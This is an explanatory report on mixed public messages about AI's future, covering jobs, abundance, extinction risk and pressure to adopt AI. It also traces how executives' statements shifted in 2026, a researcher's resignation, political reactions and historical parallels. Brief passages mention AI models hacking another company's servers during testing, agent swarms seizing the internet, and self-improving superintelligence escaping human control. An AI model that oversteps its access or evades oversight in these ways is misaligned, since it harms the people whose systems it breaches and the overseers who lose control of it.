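# Mixed messages about AI: job loss, abundance and extinction in popular commentary and public opinion

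## What are the mixed messages about AI's future?

People hear that artificial intelligence (AI) will take a large share of jobs, that it will make most things cheap and plentiful, that it might kill everyone, and that they should start using it soon. These messages are hard to reconcile, but company heads, scientists, investors, reporters and politicians all repeat them, and often one person repeats several.

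Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the AI system Claude, described both benefits and dangers in his September 12, 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, speed up economic growth and "create a world of abundance and empowerment". He explained that he had personal reasons to care, because his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. In the next paragraph he listed the dangers, among them losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and "serious economic disruption". The essay urged the industry to slow down. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could be capable of seizing control of the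 internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei had argued both points for years. He set out the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 and the risks in a companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. He thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be, and that the risks are the only obstacle to a good future for humanity.

The Irish Times column *AI has an awful image problem* (April 2026) calls the wider pattern "mixed messaging". AI executives promise to cure disease, tackle climate change and bring "radical abundance", but they also warn of disrupted jobs, cyberattacks, biological threats and risks to human existence. The columnist thought this mixture had helped to sour Americans on AI. He may well be right, but he didn't test the claim, and he also mentioned other worries, such as child safety and giant data centres. A year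 earlier, CNN (2025) described the same habit more harshly, as a Silicon Valley script in which AI will fix everything but has to ruin everything first.

### Some terms, and who is talking

*Technological unemployment* is job loss that occurs when machines take over work faster than new work for people appears. If a bank replaces its clerks with software and the clerks soon find other jobs, the bank has automated some work without causing lasting technological unemployment.

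*Abundance* is the promised state in which AI makes most goods and services very cheap and plentiful. The Week's *Future of generative AI* describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's extreme version, in which technology can do all economically valuable work at close to zero cost.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no settled meaning. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so anyone who predicts AGI in this sense is also predicting something about the labour market. Reporters tend to use the term more loosely, for AI that matches or beats people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* refers to AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

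*P(doom)*, where the p stands for probability, is a person's subjective estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean that every human dies, while others use it to mean that humans lose control for good.

At the end of 2026, AI can already carry out long computer tasks with little or no supervision. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it now produces most of the code at major AI companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing, though some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails.

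Public commentary on AI's future comes from roughly four groups. Company leaders, such as Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, sell the systems they describe and see new models before the public does. Researchers study or invent the technology and disagree sharply with one another. The Current reported that at an August 2026 conference in Las Vegas, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton urged people to take the long-term dangers seriously, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng objected to the tone of the public conversation. Investors fund AI and are often optimistic about it, like Marc Andreessen, who expects a techno-utopia. Journalists and politicians mostly interpret what the others say, though politicians can also pass laws based on it.

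The same statement about AI's future can also be a forecast, a warning and a sales pitch at once, which is a good part of why listeners get suspicious. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong. A warning is meant to prevent what it describes, so it may never come true if people heed it. A sales pitch is meant to get people to buy, invest or sign up.

### "AI will cause mass unemployment"

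The best-known version comes from Amodei. In May 2025 he told the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast is grim, but it falls well short of "most jobs". Entry-level office work is only one part of employment, and at 20% unemployment four in five people in the workforce would still have a job.

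The Axios columnists also described how AI might cause job losses. AI systems would match people at more and more tasks until business leaders noticed the savings, more or less all at once. Those leaders would first stop creating new positions, then stop filling vacancies, and then replace existing staff with AI agents. Past technologies eventually created more jobs than they destroyed, and the columnists allowed that AI might too. But they worried about how fast the change could come and how many occupations it could reach.

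Amodei presented this as a warning ("The first step is warn") and suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue, perhaps 3%, to share the gains. It is weaker as a forecast, since, as CNN noted, he cited no research for the 50% figure. He also gave the interview after a day on stage promoting the capabilities of his company's new model, and he acknowledged the contradiction between the promotion and the warning.

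His period of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so it is too early to judge the prediction. By July 2026, Anthropic's own head of economics was arguing that AI had not materially raised US unemployment (Fortune, 2026), and several AI executives had softened their language, according to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026).

### "AI will bring abundance"

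Here the claims are larger and the dates vaguer. Amodei's timeline of five to ten years applies to curing diseases. Bostrom's world of nearly free work is a thought experiment with no date. The businessman Stephen Messer is among the most confident. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) denied that doom is coming and instead announced "the most magical age in human history".

So people use the same word for a conditional forecast and an unconditional promise. Amodei's good future depends on people handling AI carefully. Messer accuses those who tell the doom story of "selling you something", but people could as easily accuse those who promise the magical age of the same thing.

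Abundance also concerns how much an economy can produce, which doesn't determine who gets it. A factory that runs without workers may make very cheap shoes, but its former workers still need money to buy them. Altman came close to this point when he said that societies which have spent centuries managing scarcity must quickly learn to manage abundance. He added that capitalism has relied on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that the balance shifts if people can't outwork a GPU (the kind of chip that runs AI). He didn't think anyone knew what to do about it, as Fortune reported in March 2026. The Irish Times columnist suggested that the logical answer was to move taxes from income to capital. On this view, the same automation may bring both plenty for buyers and unemployment for workers.

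### "AI may end humanity"

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes it as saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is more a warning than a forecast, since it gives no date or probability.

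ABC News sorted the doomsday scenarios into two kinds. An AI might improve itself into a superintelligence that controls people, or a hostile state or criminal might use AI as a weapon, for instance to create and spread a deadly disease. Neither has to end in extinction, because people controlled by a machine are still alive and a disease that kills most of the world's population leaves some survivors. Speakers often switch between these outcomes, and listeners may reasonably take "doom" to mean whichever one they fear most.

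The numbers that do appear are p(doom) estimates, which are harder to compare than they look. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic's head of alignment science (the study of how to make AI do what people intend) agreed that AI could kill humanity. He put the odds of that happening within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An earlier Axios *Behind the Curtain* column, on "doom or boom", reported that Amodei put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, with no deadline, and said that otherwise things would go "really, really great". A 10% chance is much more urgent if it applies to the next decade than if it has no deadline. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than either man. He has written that many researchers expect everyone on Earth to die if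 people build a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions. His prediction depends on someone building such a machine, and he doesn't say when that will happen.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that talk of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. But many technology bosses dismiss extinction altogether, as Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* documents, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella has promised abundance for all eight billion people without the warnings of catastrophe.

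### "Adopt AI now or be left behind"

Unlike the others, the last message is an instruction to the listener. Its most widely read example is an essay that Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted on X in February 2026. According to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), the post had 73 million views within two days by X's count, which is not very reliable.

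Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version of the essay, compared the present to February 2020, just before Covid changed everyday life. He wrote that AI could already do the technical part of his job, and that lawyers, accountants, doctors and designers would have the same experience in one to five years, if not sooner. He advised readers to pay $20 a month for the best version of Claude or ChatGPT, spend an hour a day experimenting with it, build up some savings, and follow him on X to find out which model was best. He told them to act right away because the "brief window" in which early users stand out would soon close.

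Shumer forecasts disruption, warns people he says he cares about, and recommends products from the industry he works and invests in. None of that makes him insincere, and some of his advice, such as keeping savings and being careful with debt, is sensible however AI develops.

Shumer's own claims weaken this argument, though, as he partly admits. He writes that AI is a general substitute for mental work and that it is also getting better at whatever a displaced worker might retrain for. If so, learning to use AI can only delay the problem, and he says that even in the jobs he considers safest, the protections merely "buy time". He also concedes that the advantage of being early disappears once everyone has caught on, so the advice may help one reader get ahead of her colleagues but can't help all of them do so at once.

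Objections came quickly. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer…*, accepted that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. A March 2026 commentary in Fortune criticized the industry's wider habit of telling people that they should already have a team of AI agents or will soon be unemployed. It called this "a leap attached to a threat" and suggested it might be one reason people were adopting AI more slowly than its makers hoped. Terri Horton, a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 5*, argued that telling workers to learn AI or be left behind is not an adequate answer to the loss of their jobs, which calls for a response from society as a whole.

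### Two questions

These messages can be consistent even when they describe incompatible futures, because a person can believe that both futures are possible. Extinction would rule out a life of cheap goods, and it is strange to hurry people into learning a tool that will soon do their work without them. But most of the speakers say "could", and they attach different dates and conditions to what they say. Whether the messages fit together depends on those details.

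Another question is how hearing all four messages together affects people. The Axios columnists thought that almost every version of the industry's pitch now sounds suspicious. In their view, many people who are told that today's AI will transform their lives find little in their own experience to support the claim. When people hear that future AI will be vastly more powerful and possibly lethal, they ask why anyone is racing to build it. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) reported that Altman conceded in an August 2026 podcast that the industry had explained the benefits poorly. These are the impressions of people who work in the industry or write about it. Someone who hears all four messages might become frightened, stop believing any of them, feel both hopeful and afraid, or carry on as usual.

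## What have AI leaders and commentators said, and how has it changed?

Some of the people making these predictions have been doing so for more than ten years, so anyone can check how far they have changed their minds. In May and June 2026, several executives became more optimistic about jobs, though their full statements usually show a smaller change than the climbdown some reporters described. In September, the argument over extinction, which AI researchers had been having among themselves for years, reached the general public after a little-known researcher resigned from Anthropic.

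The table lists the main speakers' positions on the four messages. A blank cell doesn't mean that the speaker has no view.

| Speaker | Job loss | Abundance | Extinction | Adopt AI now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015: his job is to help people "destroy jobs". 2023: jobs will go. May 2026: fewer losses so far than he expected | March 2026: societies must learn to manage abundance | 2015: probably the greatest threat to humanity. September 2026: supports slower development | May 2026: companies realised they had to take AI coding tools seriously to stay competitive |
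| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years. June 2026: lasting job loss is a "decent possibility" | October 2024 and September 2026: cures for disease, faster growth | 2025: 25% chance that things go very badly. September 2026: slow down | June 2026: the whole world should experiment with AI |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | By April 2026: work will become optional | Implied by optional work | Up to 20%. September 2026: joins the call to slow down | |
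| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | July 2026: the loss of half of American jobs is "complete nonsense" | | July 2026: the end of humanity is "complete nonsense" too | July 2026: scaring people away from AI is the greater danger |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Mid-2026: AI will create more opportunity than it destroys | Expects a techno-utopia | | |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | 2024: AI replaces labour. Early 2026: most office tasks automated in 12 to 18 months. June 2026: "tasks" doesn't mean jobs | | | |
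| Geoffrey Hinton, scientist | | | 10–20%. August 2026: take the long-term dangers seriously | |

### Statements up to early 2026

Altman has the longest record on jobs. In 2014 he warned of "a new idle class" and considered universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, as a remedy, according to the Noahpinion blog post *AI's big messaging pivot*. In 2015 he was telling people that his job "is to help people destroy jobs", according to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*. In 2021 he expected the price of many kinds of labour to "fall toward zero". In 2023 he told The Atlantic that "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop", and complained that many people working on AI pretended it would only supplement human work.

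Those quotations leave out the optimism about work that Altman expressed before 2026. In 2024 he wrote that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", even if the new activities don't look like real jobs to us today. On a podcast in June 2025 he said that a lot of jobs would go away, but that people had always been good at finding new things to do and he didn't believe this would ever run out. Jobs can disappear without causing mass unemployment if new ones appear fast enough. His 2014 and 2021 remarks are harder to reconcile with that optimism, so he probably did change his mind, but mostly before 2026. Noahpinion calls the change more evolution than revolution.

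Altman's statements about extinction go back just as far. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". *Experts are highly concerned*, a guide to AI risk that quotes both remarks, adds that he later said less about the dangers. He raised them again in September 2026.

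Amodei moved from benefits in his 2024 essay to job losses in his May 2025 interview, and then to a long list of dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In that essay he repeated his forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs and, according to Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), predicted economic growth of 10–20% and an extreme concentration of wealth. His forecast therefore combines job loss with abundance. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a post on the blog TheZvi, found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

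Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said at Davos in 2024 that AI models "are fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Early in 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months.

Musk thinks that AI will make work optional. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, presented this view alongside the warnings of Amodei and Suleyman. Musk's forecast about jobs also implies abundance, because work is optional only if people can live without wages. He has also put the risk of extinction as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

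Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. His estimate of 10–20% is among the most widely quoted in the field, but reporters describe it differently. Axios gives it as the chance that AI causes human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives it as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe.

### A softer message about jobs

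In April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would cause human extinction and threatened murder, Angelo reported. The manifesto doesn't show where he got that fear, or that anything an executive had said led to the attack. In a separate case, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre. The shooter left a note that read "no data centers", which suggests a local grievance.

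Angelo reported the attack alongside a plea for restraint from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Lehane had told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He objected to both extremes, which he described as people who promise that everyone will live in beachside homes and paint in watercolours, and doomers who take a very dark view of humanity. He wanted the industry to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. This was a change of emphasis, though not a contradiction, from a year earlier, when he had stressed the need to "really be straight up" about which groups of workers AI might displace.

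Altman made his best-known statement on jobs on May 26, 2026, by video link to a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this", he said, explaining that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. According to the bank's account of the event, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), he also said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects.

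In a fuller Reuters report, reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), Altman said he had been right to raise the risk to jobs at the time and that "it still may" materialise, but that he didn't expect the kind of "jobs apocalypse" some other AI companies talk about. Part of his reason was an experiment in which he let an AI answer his messages under the label "Sam's AI". He learned how much people care about dealing with a person, went back to answering some messages himself, and concluded that many jobs contain a human part that AI won't replace. One executive's experience with his messages is weak evidence about the labour market, and Altman cited no job numbers.

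So he withdrew a forecast about speed, became more hopeful about the long run, and did not rule out the risk. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) called this a reversal of his June 2025 warnings. But he had also said on the same podcast as those warnings that people would never run out of things to do, so his position changed less than the headline suggests.

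The case that Amodei reversed his position is weaker still. The evidence is a remark from May 2026 in which he doesn't admit to being wrong, although Rogelberg wrote that both men were "admitting they were wrong". Amodei said that when AI takes over 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which then expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. For example, an accountant might spend 36 hours a week preparing accounts and four hours advising clients. If AI prepared the accounts, she could spend all 40 hours giving advice and serve ten times as many clients. She would keep her job as long as enough clients wanted the advice.

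That last condition is why several executives began to invoke the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that when steam engines burned coal more efficiently, people used more coal, because engines had become cheaper to run. If advice, software or legal work follows the same pattern, lower prices will bring in so many new customers that employers need more workers. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects this in programming, security, marketing and law. Noahpinion argues that he is probably right for now, but that an AI that beats people at every task could serve the new customers too.

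Amodei seems to have the same limit in mind. He had added a hopeful account of how jobs change while AI can do only part of them, but he kept his warning about what may follow. In June 2026, after the remark about the 10%, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom". He expected AI to open new economic opportunities and mentioned teams of only a few people already building businesses with revenues in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But he still saw "a decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, perhaps because it broadly replicates human thinking. He worried that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He proposed starting with better data and tax incentives for keeping staff, and going as far as long-term income support for much of the workforce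 if demand for labour fell permanently.

Anthropic hadn't dropped the warning either. In the same week as Altman's interview, its co-founder Chris Olah told an AI ethics conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" that AI would "displace human labor at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* treated the two appearances as signs of warring camps. The two men do differ in tone and in what they expect, but their literal claims are closer than the article suggests, since Olah spoke of a possibility and Altman said the risk might yet materialise.

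"I said 'tasks'", Suleyman told The Verge in June 2026, explaining that a job can survive when AI takes over some of its tasks. He had said "tasks" to the Financial Times, but he had also said that AI would fully automate *most* of the tasks in several named professions, and two years earlier he had called the technology labour-replacing without making that distinction. Listeners therefore had reason to hear a threat to jobs. The 12 to 18 months he had forecast had not yet passed when he spoke to The Verge, so it was too early to say the forecast was wrong.

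Gizmodo also lists Huang as a convert, which seems less fair. It quotes him saying in 2025 that the industry's job was to create computing technology "such that nobody has to program". In 2026 he complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that doomers might frighten people out of becoming software engineers, just as they had once told people not to become radiologists, who are now in short supply. The two remarks fit together a little awkwardly, but in the earlier one he also said that everybody was now a programmer, and according to Noahpinion he has consistently predicted that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. In July he told Axios (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026) that the loss of half of American jobs and the end of humanity were both "complete nonsense". The main change was in how sharply he criticised other company heads.

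Axios reported that investors such as Andreessen, Chamath Palihapitiya and Mark Pincus also argued that AI will ultimately create more opportunity than it destroys. Pincus, who holds stakes in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, said that anyone who is "really all in on AI" will have a massive advantage in securing future work, so his reassurance applies mostly to people who adopt the technology.

By the summer, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both describing ways jobs could survive, though neither had ruled out large job losses. Reporters noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

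### A resignation in September

Worry about extinction was growing inside AI companies before the public took much notice. Lichtenberg reported that in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. In a September 6 blog post, *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

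Two days later Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. A PBS NewsHour transcript from the public television station TPT includes a longer passage, in which he said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

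His argument was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, not fake. He was milder in an interview with Axios' *Scoop* (2026) than in his post, which had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on.

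Coxon insisted that the post was "not a marketing stunt". He had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), so he no longer stood to gain from a rise in the company's valuation, although he still had equity in OpenAI. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for Anthropic, though the warning could still be wrong.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly replied that Coxon was right. He estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within ten years and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes the post at length, along with one from Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Many readers missed Hubinger's qualification,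 reported by GDN Online, that he considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about systems that might soon develop and improve themselves.

People easily conflate these statements. Coxon said that AI's builders believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but it was only his own and was for a period ending in 2036. Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which is a wider category. None of the three said that Anthropic's staff put the chance of everyone dying by 2030 above 10%, though someone who combined their statements might think so.

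Coxon's post drew over 115 million views, according to Axios. The Associated Press wrote that it had reached more than 100 million people, but one person can view a post more than once. Earlier resignations drew less attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about one million, according to Lichtenberg.

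Coxon's message was much like Leike's, and Lichtenberg thinks it spread because the audience had changed. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was a few months old and data centres weren't yet a political issue. By September 2026, many Americans were already angry at the industry over local data centres and electricity prices. Lichtenberg also describes what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep running into it. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is very little evidence of whether he is right.

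Other specialists disagreed about the substance. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die". Newport, a computer scientist, was furious with Anthropic but doubted the forecast. He argued that the dangerous systems are a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safety checks and leave to run for days without supervision. He doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, and he thinks companies could stop building them at almost no cost to their projected revenue.

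The AI researcher who writes Interconnects considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thought that AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure deserved debate. His main disagreement with the pessimists was over their expectation that AI that helps build better AI would lead to extremely rapid growth in ability. He expected the gains to dwindle, because models were still weak at intuition and creativity and people still had to allocate resources and make decisions. He also accepted that Coxon was sincere and that many employees of the leading labs held similar views.

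### How politicians responded

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action within days. Their proposals had little in common. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, urged prudent policymaking and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

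Some Republicans shared the alarm. Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas called the risk "scary as hell" and that Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked House Speaker Mike Johnson for a special session on AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Johnson, however, gave no sign of planning a broad AI law, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

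President Donald Trump rejected the warnings. On September 10 he told reporters that he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction but worried about losing the lead over China. Two days later Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Musk echoed him. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". On September 14 Trump responded in several posts, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

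In the same series of posts, Trump took credit for having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. It is hard to see what his administration had prevented, because he had just included "all other things bad" in what he called a hoax. Had he dismissed only the idea that AI will end the world, he could still have consistently believed that an AI company might do harm. His record on regulation was also less absolute than his posts. In June he had signed an executive order that Amodei welcomed as an incremental step towards a greater role for government.

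Trump also asked why the leaders of an industry would want rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). That day he phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". He and Huang agreed that the alarm was excessive but explained it in opposite ways, since Huang had suggested in July that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

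Trump's AI adviser David Sacks offered another explanation. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections. There was some coordination, since Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. According to Interconnects, he probably also asked safety groups to spread the word, but such coordination is normal for a public resignation, this was probably not a political campaign, and nobody involved seems to have known how far the post would travel.

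Politicians continued the argument through the autumn. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" before Anthropic's share sale. In late November, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after further reports of safety alarms inside the AI companies, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

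## Have earlier technologies been described the same way?

People predicted both plenty and ruin from new machines long before AI. Enough time has passed to compare three sets of twentieth-century predictions with what happened.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) early in the Great Depression, when many people thought the great age of economic growth was over. Keynes thought the economy's troubles came from growth rather than decline, because industry was learning to save labour faster than it could find new uses for it. He called the result "technological unemployment", told readers they would hear much more about it, and described it as "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

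Keynes expected living standards in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, or by about 2030, which required only steady growth of roughly 1.4% to 2.1% a year. People would then have met their basic needs, and a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy any remaining urge to work. But he feared the psychological effects. He thought no country could look forward to an age of leisure and abundance "without a dread", because people had been trained for so long to strive rather than enjoy themselves. He expected a general "nervous breakdown", of the kind he thought he saw among wealthy wives with nothing to do.

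Keynes was about right on wealth but greatly overestimated how much leisure people would have. According to a Project Syndicate column, developed countries became about as rich as he expected, but people with jobs still worked an average of 40 hours a week, and hours had not fallen since the early 1980s. He had assumed there would be no important wars and no important rise in population, but both happened. Rich countries reached the predicted income anyway, so this can't explain the missing leisure. A better explanation, which he noticed himself, is that the desire to be better off than one's neighbours may be insatiable. Average income also doesn't show who received the gains, and a country can become five times richer while many of its workers still need a full week's pay.

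### Atomic energy

In 1954 Lewis Strauss spoke publicly of both mass destruction and abundance. He chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, which built America's nuclear weapons and also promoted nuclear power. In March, after a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, he told reporters that such a bomb could be large enough to destroy any city. In September he told a gathering of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", live much longer and know of great famines only from history.

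Those children are now old and still pay for electricity by the unit. Nuclear reactors supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but they turned out to be expensive to build.

The catastrophe hasn't come either. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But it would be odd to call the warning a false alarm, because the bombs work, several countries still keep thousands of them, and a large nuclear war would kill an enormous number of people. Governments took precautions and were probably also lucky.

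Richard Heinberg wrote in *AI Utopia, AI Apocalypse, and AI Reality* (Resilience, 2025) that new technologies tend to trigger a "utopia/apocalypse reflex". New tools give people more power, and people imagine the benefits growing into a utopia and the harms into an apocalypse. With nuclear technology, however, the hope and the fear also had a common physical basis, because splitting atoms can generate electricity or destroy a city.

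### The Triple Revolution and the automation commission

In March 1964 a group of American activists, writers and academics calling themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The group included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. Two of the three revolutions were the worldwide demand for human rights and a change in weapons, which could now "obliterate civilization". The memorandum was mostly about the third, "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which offered "almost unlimited productive capacity" and needed less and less human labour.

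So the memorandum discussed abundance, job loss and annihilation, although the annihilation would come from a different technology. The committee also explained how abundance could make people poor. Most families get their income from a job. If machines replace workers, those workers can't buy what the machines make, so factories cut production and other workers lose their jobs too. The committee wanted the government to separate income from work by giving every family an adequate income as a right. It called for the "planned expansion of cybernation" rather than a slowdown.

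They set no exact date, but wrote that these changes would force radical measures "in the very near future". They thought private employers would create no significant number of new jobs in the coming years if computers spread through service industries as many experts expected. They had some evidence for their alarm. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1961, and official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. They estimated that over eight million people wanted work, twice the official count.

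Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on automation when the White House replied to the committee, and he signed the law creating the commission in August 1964. According to Conversable Economist (2014), unemployment fell from about 5.0% at that time to 3.8% by the time the commission reported in February 1966.

*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, rejected the "extreme view" that the country would soon produce so much that paid work would become obsolete. The commission's members included union leaders, the economist Robert Solow and IBM's Thomas Watson Jr., who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% in the previous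 decades. This was a substantial increase, but the commission saw no sharp break with the past.

The commission blamed unemployment on weak demand. If workers produce 3% more per hour each year and the labour force grows by 1.5%, demand must grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady, unless people work shorter hours. Output grew too slowly in the late 1950s, but after 1960 it grew slightly faster than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy.

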